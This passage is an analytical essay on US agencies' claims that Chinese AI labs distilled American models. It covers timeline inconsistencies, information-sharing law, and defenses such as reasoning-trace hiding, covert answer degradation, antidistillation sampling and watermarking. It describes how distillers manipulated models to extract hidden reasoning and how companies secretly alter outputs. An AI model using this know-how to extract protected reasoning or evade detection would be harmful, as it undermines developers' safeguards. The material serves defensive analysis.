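The agencies write that DeepSeek used the American models on its list "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but the release dates of those models do not fit that period.

| Date | US models on the DeepSeek list | DeepSeek's releases |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
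| March 2025 | | V3 update |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | R1 update, six days later |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1, two weeks after GPT-5 |
| September 29, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp, on the same day |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain part of the list. The May update of R1 could have drawn on Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, and outside developers suspected at the time that DeepSeek had used Gemini. V3.2 could have drawn on every model in the table. But the agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which sounds like the original version. Anthropic also didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September, so DeepSeek cannot have distilled it by mid-2025. The agencies either ended the period too early or included models that DeepSeek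 used later.

The dates also weaken the agencies' attack on DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure. DeepSeek published that figure in December 2024 for the original V3, so the costs it left out can't include data from Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 or GPT-5. They could include data from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the agencies don't say how much of that data DeepSeek had by then.

The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so answers from Gemini 3 Pro could have improved only later versions, such as M2.1, which MiniMax released in December.

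Some of the model names are doubtful too. OpenAI has sold GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but nothing called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano". Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, although OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024, well before the campaign the agencies describe. The agencies may have meant GPT-3.5. The same list has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and its popular name, Nano Banana, so CyberScoop's count of 18 different models is probably too high.

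GPT-oss-20b arguably should not be on Moonshot's list. OpenAI released it as an open-weight model under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone run it, modify it and build on it commercially. Moonshot could have downloaded it and collected as many answers as it wanted on its own chips, without a false account or a reseller. The agencies object to companies that break terms of use to extract restricted capabilities. They may have listed every American model they found in Moonshot's work, whether or not Moonshot had permission to use it.

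These mistakes do not show that the central accusation is false, but they suggest that nobody carefully compared the lists with public release dates. That is a reason to be cautious about details that outsiders cannot check.

### Where the evidence comes from

The agencies published none of the data behind their attributions. That is normal when the evidence may include secret intelligence or a company's customer records, but it means readers have to trust the agencies.

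Some of the evidence clearly comes from industry. The agencies report that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and that DeepSeek's prompts asked a model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic had already reported both details in February. SecureWorld says the agencies also refer to industry disclosures when describing networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

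Other parts of the advisory go beyond what Anthropic has published. Anthropic has not publicly accused StepFun, and it dates Alibaba's campaigns to April through July 2026, whereas the agencies date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025. The description of StepFun's account pools suggests that the source knew something about how the company organized its work. That could have been an intelligence source, or equally an American company, since several Chinese developers used Claude to write their distillation software. It is therefore unclear how much of the advisory is independent of the American companies.

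### What the agencies say about the Chinese government

The agencies write that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies use the word in that sense, they see a 20% to 45% chance that the government did not know.

SecureWorld notes that the agencies infer that the Chinese government was aware of the campaigns, but present no direct evidence that it ordered or coordinated them. CyberScoop went further, reporting that political leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice without directing it. The agencies don't claim encouragement in their summary.

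A government could easily know about distillation without taking part in it. American companies had been publicly accusing DeepSeek of it since early 2025, so Chinese officials who followed the news knew at least about the allegation. Evidence that an official had approved a campaign, paid for it or received its results would matter more than evidence that the government knew. According to The Next Web, a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

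### Partnerships since the October deadline

Trump gave officials 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships under section 4(c). As of early December, no agency appears to have announced a partnership, named a participating company or described a joint exercise under that section.

There is no public evidence that the partnerships exist, but the officials may still have carried out the order. Trump did not tell them to publish anything. A company may not want customers to know that it works with an intelligence agency, and the NSA would not want distillers to know which of their methods it has discovered.

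The clearest sign of contact came in August, before the deadline. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said there were "a lot of conversations" with industry, especially with the developers of frontier models, DiMolfetta reports. But Kosiba's reported remarks were about getting access to the companies' models. The NSA wants that access for its own work and to test how dangerous new models are, and neither use protects the models against distillation.

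The AI Security Center, which was supposed to be the channel for the partnerships, was renamed because Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The NSA's page for the center, now titled *Super Intelligence Security Center*, describes its aims but not its results. The NSA describes the center's field as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Distillation could count as "revealing", at least when a model gives away reasoning that its developer meant to hide.

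The September advisory contains threat intelligence, one of the forms of help that Trump listed, but it is not a partnership either. Of its three authors, CISA has the most experience in warning private companies, but it now has less capacity to do so. Michael Daniel says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA has been sending fewer alerts because it has less staff and money. Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange intelligence about hackers.

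Two bills in Congress would define the government's tasks more clearly. One, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced in April, would create a voluntary, confidential way for developers to report attacks to the government. It would also require the government to publish best practices and report to Congress on who carries out the attacks, how they work and how much they contribute to Chinese models. Just Security argues that such reports would build a public record that Congress could use for oversight. The September advisory gives the government's conclusions without the evidence.

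A newer proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would give the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), NIST would first have to define a distillation attack, which Trump did not do in NSPM-11. It would then develop voluntary standards for preventing attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill's sponsors, Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides, also want a roundtable of government and industry at NIST, but it would cover the use of AI to defend critical infrastructure, so it would not by itself give AI companies a place to share information about distillers.

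### Why competitors share cautiously

The closest thing AI companies have to a place for sharing evidence of distillation is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced AI. A developer that finds a suspicious pool of accounts can ask the other members whether they have seen the same one. For example, an account that sends 500 programming questions a day to Claude may look harmless until OpenAI reports that someone with the same payment card is sending the same questions to GPT.

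The members are competitors, however, so antitrust law applies to what they exchange. Courts judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Just Security expects narrow exchanges about distillation to pass this test. But a company's lawyers have to assess each exchange separately, and cautious lawyers will delay some exchanges and prevent others.

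Some exchanges are also riskier than others. A competitor would learn little about the sender's business from a list of internet addresses that a reseller uses, but a great deal from details of what customers buy, how much they use and what they pay. If two companies agreed not to serve a certain customer, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott. A campaign against distillers could involve all three, since the companies identify distillers partly by their payments and usage and then want to keep them out.

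The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reasoned in their 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity that information about threats is usually technical and very different from information about prices, output or business plans. If distillation counts as a cybersecurity threat, the statement would cover much of what AI companies need to exchange, but the agencies wrote it with hackers in mind. The Law Reform Institute, the Just Security author's organization, has asked the agencies for a new statement on distillation and other risks to AI security.

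### The 2015 law and its expiry dates

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies firmer protection. A company that follows the act's rules when sharing signs of a cyber threat with the government or another company does not violate antitrust law and is protected against lawsuits over the sharing. It must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The act also overrides other laws that would forbid the sharing. For material that qualifies, this should remove companies' worry that disclosing customers' messages would violate the Stored Communications Act.

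It is uncertain how much information about distillation would qualify. The act covers unauthorized efforts to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information in it. Attempts to expose hidden reasoning traces fit this definition fairly well because the traces are confidential, but collecting ordinary answers fits less well because the developer sold them to the person who asked. The act also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. A distiller who uses personal subscriptions could come close to this exception, although false identities and attempts to bypass security measures would make it less likely to apply.

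Even where the antitrust protection applies, the act does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, prices or plans for future competition. A list of suspected accounts could look like a threat indicator or a customer list, depending on what the company includes.

Daniel thinks the current definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but told Roll Call that Congress should "absolutely" update them to include distillation attacks. He suggests renewing the act unchanged for a few years to give Congress time to update the definitions.

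The act's original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. Since then it has lapsed and returned several times, with Congress renewing it only for short periods through temporary funding bills. One renewal was due to end on September 30, 2026, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that a new funding package would move the date to December 11. The act was therefore still in force in early December, days from expiring.

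The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will not support one without an amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is largely about the agency CISA, which is separate from the act but has the same initials. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defense bill. Only the House version of the bill includes one, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

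Daniel has not seen "too much change" among companies that already exchange information, but he thinks the uncertainty may discourage others from starting. It is more likely to deter AI companies than longer-standing members of groups like his, because the AI companies are still working out what to exchange about distillation. A lawyer who has to approve a new arrangement in December 2026 cannot be sure that the protection will still exist in January. Anything companies share during a lapse is unprotected unless Congress later restores the protection retroactively, as one Senate bill proposed after the 2025 lapse.

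### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, whose reports on distillation are the most detailed, is fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. The Secretary of War and the NSA director, who are both part of the Pentagon, are two of the four officials supposed to develop the partnerships.

Courts have disagreed about Anthropic's supply chain risk designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one version to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November note from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

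Some cooperation continues despite the dispute. DiMolfetta, citing The New York Times, reports that exceptions let the NSA use versions of Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally. The agency uses the model to test the defenses of American military networks and evaluates how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in a separate dispute over export controls.

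Information about distillers could continue to flow in the same way, and NSPM-11 lets agencies make exceptions for sharing threat intelligence. But Anthropic's lawyers may hesitate to give a Pentagon agency detailed records of how the company monitors its customers and controls its models. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Yet the NSA advises American developers to use much the same ability to secretly change the answers they give suspected distillers.

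## How companies detect and blunt distillation

Distillers use the same service as paying customers. A company that wants to stop them must either tell the two groups apart or limit what anyone can learn from its model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic try to do both. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. Anthropic had published a similar account in October.

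### Checking who the customer is

The sign-up checks that companies use to enforce their regional bans can also stop some distillers. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that distillers most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Such programs often come with free credits or higher limits, which is probably why distillers used them. Stricter checks are hardest on honest applicants with little paperwork, such as students and new startups.

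A company can also give new accounts fewer functions. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that API accounts opened after August 31, 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, a function that distillers had misused. This makes bans more effective, because an operator who loses an old account can't regain the function by opening a new one. However, some honest developers have to update their software.

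Someone with genuine documents can pass an identity check and then resell the access, so Anthropic has also been banning accounts faster. According to 许, it has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began. On the busiest day of the Alibaba campaign, each account sent about 850 requests on average. At that rate, an account banned after two hours would have sent about 70, so a distiller would need a great many accounts to build a large dataset. Neither identity checks nor bans affect a developer who only buys conversation logs.

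### Recognizing distillers by their behavior

After sign-up, the company can watch for warning signs, such as an account using its full allowance at once. SecureWorld lists others from the September advisory: accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of requests on a single topic. CyberInsider also mentions round-the-clock use and accounts shared across internet addresses.

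Anthropic has trained classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to recognize prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning that would make good training data. Other tools check for links between accounts, such as the payment methods that DeepSeek's accounts shared. The company can then judge the linked accounts' combined traffic as if it came from one customer.

Honest customers can show some of the same signs. A business that uses an AI agent to process insurance claims might send repetitive prompts day and night. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) warns that heavy business use can resemble distillation, so high volume alone doesn't prove that a customer is distilling a model.

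Even a very accurate detector will mostly catch honest customers if distillers are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company has 10 million accounts and that 24,000 of them are fraudulent, the number Anthropic reported in February. A detector catches 99% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags about 23,800 distillers and 99,800 honest customers, so only about one flag in five is right. In general, the share of correct flags is

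$$P = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the fraudulent share of all accounts (here 0.24%), $s$ is the share of fraudulent accounts that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags. A lower $f$ makes a large difference:

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Distillers caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,760 | 99,760 | 19% |
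| 0.1% | 23,760 | 9,976 | 70% |
| 0.01% | 23,760 | 998 | 96% |

Catching every distiller instead of 99% would add only 240 correct flags and leave the false alarms unchanged.

A second test can reduce the false alarms. If it also wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, only about 1,000 honest accounts fail both. In practice the mistakes are related, because the insurance business would trigger the alarms for volume, repetition and round-the-clock use at once. Links between accounts are better evidence, because an honest business may run its software all night but has little reason to register hundreds of accounts under different names.

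How a company responds to a flagged account should depend on how reliable the flag is. If four flags in five are wrong, the company can still send flagged accounts to a human reviewer, but it can't reasonably ban them. Even a correct ban on a reseller's account cuts off any ordinary customers who share it.

### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are especially good training material, so companies have stopped showing them in full. The full trace stays on the company's servers, and the customer gets a summary with the complete answer. As Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), OpenAI does this with its o-series models and Anthropic with Claude 4. Many companies also once widely offered the token probabilities that Hinton's method needs, but have since restricted access to them.

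许 reports that Anthropic tested how much training on summaries instead of full traces hurts a distiller. A student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while a student trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The difference is substantial, but the second student was still good at the task. The article doesn't give that student's score before training, so we can't tell how much it learned from the summaries.

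Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such comparisons stop too early, because a serious developer would continue with reinforcement learning after distillation, as DeepSeek did in developing R1. In their experiments, distillation mainly made it more likely that at least one of many attempts at a problem would succeed, and reinforcement learning then made successes more frequent. After both stages, student models trained on material based on summaries had improved about as much as those trained on full traces.

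Javaheri and colleagues tested this on mathematics with student models of at most 3 billion weights, so the result may not hold for large models that fix software. They also tried it with summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the results before publishing. They conclude that a defense probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct the approximate reasoning. A company could also shorten the answers, but then a mathematician who asks for a proof wouldn't get all the steps they need.

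Distillers also target models' hidden reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an operation that began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to obtain protected reasoning, but did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into stored conversations. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported a flaw affecting OpenAI's reasoning traces in October.

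Both companies say their protection has since become much better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests a 90% to 99% cut in the data that distillers collect. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the more precise claim that the number of extracted reasoning tokens is "10 to 100 times lower". In OpenAI's tests, an average of 54.0% of attempts to extract a model's reasoning succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but only 0.2% succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

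These figures measure different things. Anthropic estimates how much reasoning distillers obtained, but only for the distillers it has noticed. OpenAI counts successes in its own tests, which cover only the kinds of attack its staff thought of. Neither figure shows whether distillers now collect fewer final answers, which are also useful for training.

Part of Anthropic's improvement comes from a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It reportedly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests by mistake, or fewer than 1,000 in every million. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts expensive, but it also charges honest customers whose requests are blocked by mistake.

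Even a large increase in cost might not deter distillers. At the prices assumed earlier, 800,000 reasoning samples would cost $100,000. If the same amount of reasoning became 10 to 100 times as expensive, it would cost $1 million to $10 million, still little compared with the $500 million assumed for training a frontier model. Just Security argues that companies' technical defenses have not changed the underlying incentives and will not deter Chinese developers. Limits on volume may matter more than price, since a developer can't get around them by paying more per token.

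The defenses also cost Anthropic money. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, each trillion would be worth $25 million, though much of the traffic was probably input, which is cheaper. The company admits that doing nothing would be easier, because distillers are paying customers. It wants other developers and platforms to adopt similar defenses, since distillers could otherwise switch to less protected models.

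Honest users lose useful information when a company hides traces. A programmer can't see where an agent went wrong and has to rely on a summary that may omit the mistake. Safety researchers use traces to look for signs that a model is cheating on a task or ignoring an instruction, and a summary can leave out those signs. A company can give selected researchers the full traces, but their access then depends on the company they are studying.

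### Changing the answers

A company can change the answers it gives a suspected distiller instead of closing the account, as the September advisory recommends. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest giving the account shallower reasoning, a different but still correct way of reaching the answer, or variations in style. CyberInsider describes degraded responses as a measure for when the company is highly confident in its suspicion.

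The agencies want companies to keep the change secret so that a distiller doesn't switch to another account or provider, but to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about it.

Making a model's reasoning shallower harms distillers and honest customers alike. Giving a different correct solution hardly affects an honest customer, but that solution may also be good training material. Varying the style would make it harder for a student model to learn a consistent one, but developers who distill for programming skills care less about that. Small errors may not harm the student much either, since Guha and colleagues found that removing bad answers from their training data did not significantly improve results.

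The NSA, CISA and FBI report that some distillers test answers for tampering. They could therefore notice worse answers sooner than honest customers, who have no reason to run such tests and may spend hours looking for the mistake in their own work.

With the first detector in the example above, about four honest customers would get worse answers for every distiller who did. The companies would have to use a much more reliable detector or limit the changes to accounts they have investigated closely. SecureWorld adds that legitimate heavy users may reasonably wonder whether a company is quietly degrading their answers, now that the agencies have published their advice.

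The exception for evaluators is hard to apply because independent evaluators, like distillers, send thousands of repetitive questions from new accounts. If the company doesn't recognize an evaluator, the evaluator may unknowingly test a degraded model and publish misleading scores. Distillers also have a reason to pose as evaluators, so companies would need to verify evaluators too.

Anthropic has already used a related method. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of Claude Code's source code, which showed that Anthropic's API secretly added made-up tool definitions to the instructions in some sessions. A developer who trained a student model on recordings of those sessions would presumably teach it about tools that don't exist. The made-up tools should have little effect on honest users as long as Claude doesn't try to use them.

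Most published tests of defenses that change a model's outputs have had discouraging results. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine defense configurations on three sets of test questions and found that most offered little protection, even against the simplest distiller.

### Antidistillation sampling

Researchers have looked for changes to a model's answers that harm a student model trained on them more than they harm the person reading them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes which tokens the teacher model outputs. When several tokens are reasonable continuations, the method favors the ones that would make a student worse if it trained on them.

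The company doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. For each possible next token, the method estimates how training on it would affect the proxy:

$$\Delta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

- $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far and $x_{t+1}$ is the possible next token.
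- $\theta_P$ stands for the proxy's weights, and $p$ is the probability that a model gives to the token.
- $\ell$ is the proxy's loss on a set of tasks that the company wants to protect, such as mathematics problems. A higher loss means worse performance.
- The expression in the large brackets gives the proxy's weights after one small training step, of size $\eta$, on the token.

If $\Delta$ is positive, training on the token makes the proxy worse. Calculating it exactly would require a training step and a complete test for every token in the vocabulary, at every position. Savani and colleagues use a shortcut. They calculate once which direction of change in the weights, $g = \nabla\ell(\theta_P)$, makes the proxy worse at the tasks, and save a copy of the proxy that they have moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction. They then compare the two versions:

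$$\widehat{\Delta}(\cdot\mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

A token that the damaged copy considers more probable than the original does is one that would push a student toward the damage. The teacher, with weights $\theta_T$, draws its next token from adjusted probabilities:

$$x_{t+1}\sim\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)+\lambda\,\widehat{\Delta}(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\Big)$$

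Here $\tau$ is the temperature, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose the teacher gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, and the added term is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second. The probabilities become about 43% and 57%, so the teacher is now slightly more likely to choose the more harmful word. A nonsensical word with a probability of one in a million would remain very rare with the same added term, which keeps the text readable when $\lambda$ is small. Each token requires running both versions of the proxy, which adds only modest computation if the proxy is much smaller than the teacher.

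Savani and colleagues tested the defense on two sets of math problems, using a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights as the teacher, a Qwen model with 3 billion as the proxy, and a Llama model with 3 billion as the student. With the defense on, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems, but training on its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature alone had the same effect only when the teacher's text was so random that the teacher solved only 20%. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so the defense can work even when the defender doesn't know which model the distiller is training.

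But the method also makes the teacher worse. Libon and colleagues estimate that it lowers the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. They then repeated the original test with small, realistic increases in what attackers could do, which reversed the conclusion that the defense works. They recommend that every test state how many requests the attacker can send, how many different prompts it has, and which API functions it can use.

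The effect can also disappear with further training. Javaheri and colleagues applied the defense at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student did worse after distillation but caught up almost completely after reinforcement learning. It also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the distiller still gained from the altered traces. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the teacher was too bad to be worth copying. The researchers think even the 10% loss is probably too much for a company to accept. Their student had only half a billion weights, but the objection that the defense weakens the teacher applies to models of any size.

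Newer methods try to do less harm to honest users:

- *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the trace after the teacher has finished while keeping the answer correct. Students trained on the rewritten traces fell to about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, which is close to random guessing. A variant that replaced only 30 tokens per trace had little effect.
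- *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of the trace so that the distiller is less likely to notice.
- *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether the altered reasoning is still fluent and usable, as well as whether the teacher's answers are right.

All of these methods alter visible reasoning traces, but the leading American companies already hide theirs. For those companies, the main benefit would be the ability to show more of the reasoning again with less risk. This would be safe only if the methods also withstood reinforcement learning, which remains the methods' main weakness.

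### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's text. In a common design, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves at each position, and the model slightly favors one half. A reader sees nothing unusual, but the company can count the favored tokens. If 300 of 500 tokens come from the favored half, rather than the 250 expected without a watermark, the odds of a count at least that high occurring by chance are roughly one in 200,000.

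A student that trains on enough watermarked text can pick up the pattern, so the company can later look for it in the student's answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that its rewriting method also leaves a mark that researchers can detect in students with essentially no false alarms. A watermark does not prevent distillation, but it stays in the text when a reseller sells its conversation logs, which is an advantage over account checks and behavioral detection. The company has to add the watermark before the distiller collects the answers, and the distiller may be able to weaken it by rewording the text before training.

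A fingerprint requires no such preparation, because it relies on traits that the student picks up from the teacher anyway. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, propose a statistical test for these traits. They train two groups of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning traces and the other only on reference answers, then check which group the suspect model resembles in how well it predicts the teacher's reasoning. With a Qwen teacher of 7 billion weights and Llama suspects of 3 billion, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 2%, so it should wrongly flag at most about 2% of independently trained models.

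The result is preliminary, and real cases are harder. For a fair comparison, an investigator would have to train models similar to the suspect model, which is expensive if that model is near the frontier. The suspect model may also have learned from several teacher models and then been trained further with reinforcement learning. Even an independently trained model may have picked up some of a teacher's habits from AI-written text on the public internet. The test also requires the probability that the suspect model assigns to a particular text. Anyone can calculate this for an open-weight model, but outsiders usually can't for a model available only through an API.

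### What joint research and exercises could improve

Joint red-team exercises would improve behavioral detection more than any other form of help that NSPM-11 lists. A company can't count the distillers it misses. If a government team secretly ran 500 distillation accounts and the company found 300, both could estimate the detection rate at 60%. The team should also run accounts that imitate honest heavy users, to measure false alarms.

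Exercises could also test how well companies protect hidden traces. Outside specialists may try approaches that a company's own staff have overlooked, and their attempts would give a better idea of whether OpenAI's 0.2% figure holds up against new attacks.

Joint research would suit altered answers, antidistillation sampling and fingerprints, because academic groups have mostly tested them on small models. The partners could use the Energy Department's supercomputers to train larger student models on protected outputs, continue with reinforcement learning, and measure how much the distiller still gains. They could also train the comparison models that a fingerprint test needs, and use the same experiments to test how much of a watermark survives when a developer mixes the watermarked text with other data.

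Account checks would benefit less from either kind of work than from threat intelligence about who is behind a reseller.

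## How much Chinese models owe to American ones

Stopping unauthorized distillation would slow Chinese developers only to the extent that they depend on it. The US government believes they depend on it heavily. In the November investigation in AsiaOne, a US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

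### The case for a large share

In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI write that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. They add that these campaigns make training a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't quantify either saving in their summary.

The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for training V3, saying it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. CNAS cites an estimate that R1's fine-tuning data totaled 6.4 billion tokens. At the $25 per million assumed earlier, buying that many tokens from an American company would have cost $160,000, about 3% of $5.6 million. The agencies' objection therefore holds only if "true cost" means what American companies spent building the teacher models. By that standard, the published cost of any student model is too low,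 including those of the small models that American companies distill from their own large ones. DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs, which the figure also omits, probably cost far more than any distilled data it bought.

The House Select Committee on China concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to create R1, a finding Mahmood repeated to the committee a year later. The finding does not establish how much DeepSeek gained from distillation.

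CNAS argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for capable Chinese firms in a fiercely competitive market to distill on this scale if it didn't help them. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It points out that China has no developed industry of contractors writing expert training data, as the United States has with Scale AI, so Chinese companies may be getting this data from American models instead.

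Chinese labs' purchases of answers from American models are weaker evidence than they seem that the answers help much. The answers cost so little that buying them makes sense even if they only slightly improve the model trained on them.

In October 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which sets Anthropic's counts from February and June beside a chart of model performance on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines more than 50 benchmarks. By SCSP's approximate readings, the best Chinese model was 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and 3 points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the gap had grown to 9 points. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158.

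This timing doesn't fit the official account well. The gap was smallest in January 2025, before almost all of the distillation that the companies and agencies have described. It then widened over a year when, by the agencies' dates, more and more Chinese companies were distilling. Distillation may still have helped, since the gap could have grown further without it. SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese developers with real engineering gains.

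### What Chinese documents describe

For its November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. This evidence doesn't depend on American companies' logs, and much of it comes from the people doing the distilling.

In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They then used the plans to train a smaller model to organize such teams. Other records describe software that automates the process and workers who specialize in preparing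 the training material.

Reuters concludes that distillation in China has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Government documents encourage it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distill American models.

The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but much weaker evidence about frontier models, because most of the named projects trained small or specialized ones. Reuters also looked for documents about distillation, so the 300 it found don't show what proportion of Chinese AI work relies on it. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who had trained a Qwen model on answers from o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

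### The case for a smaller share

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open American model Olmo 3, estimated how much training data Anthropic's February count of exchanges represents. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. The table applies the same assumption to two of the companies and compares the results with known training sets.

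| Quantity | Tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, February count | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Fine-tuning data for R1, as estimated | 6.4 billion |
| Fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 | 20 billion |
| All exchanges in the February count | 150 to 400 billion |
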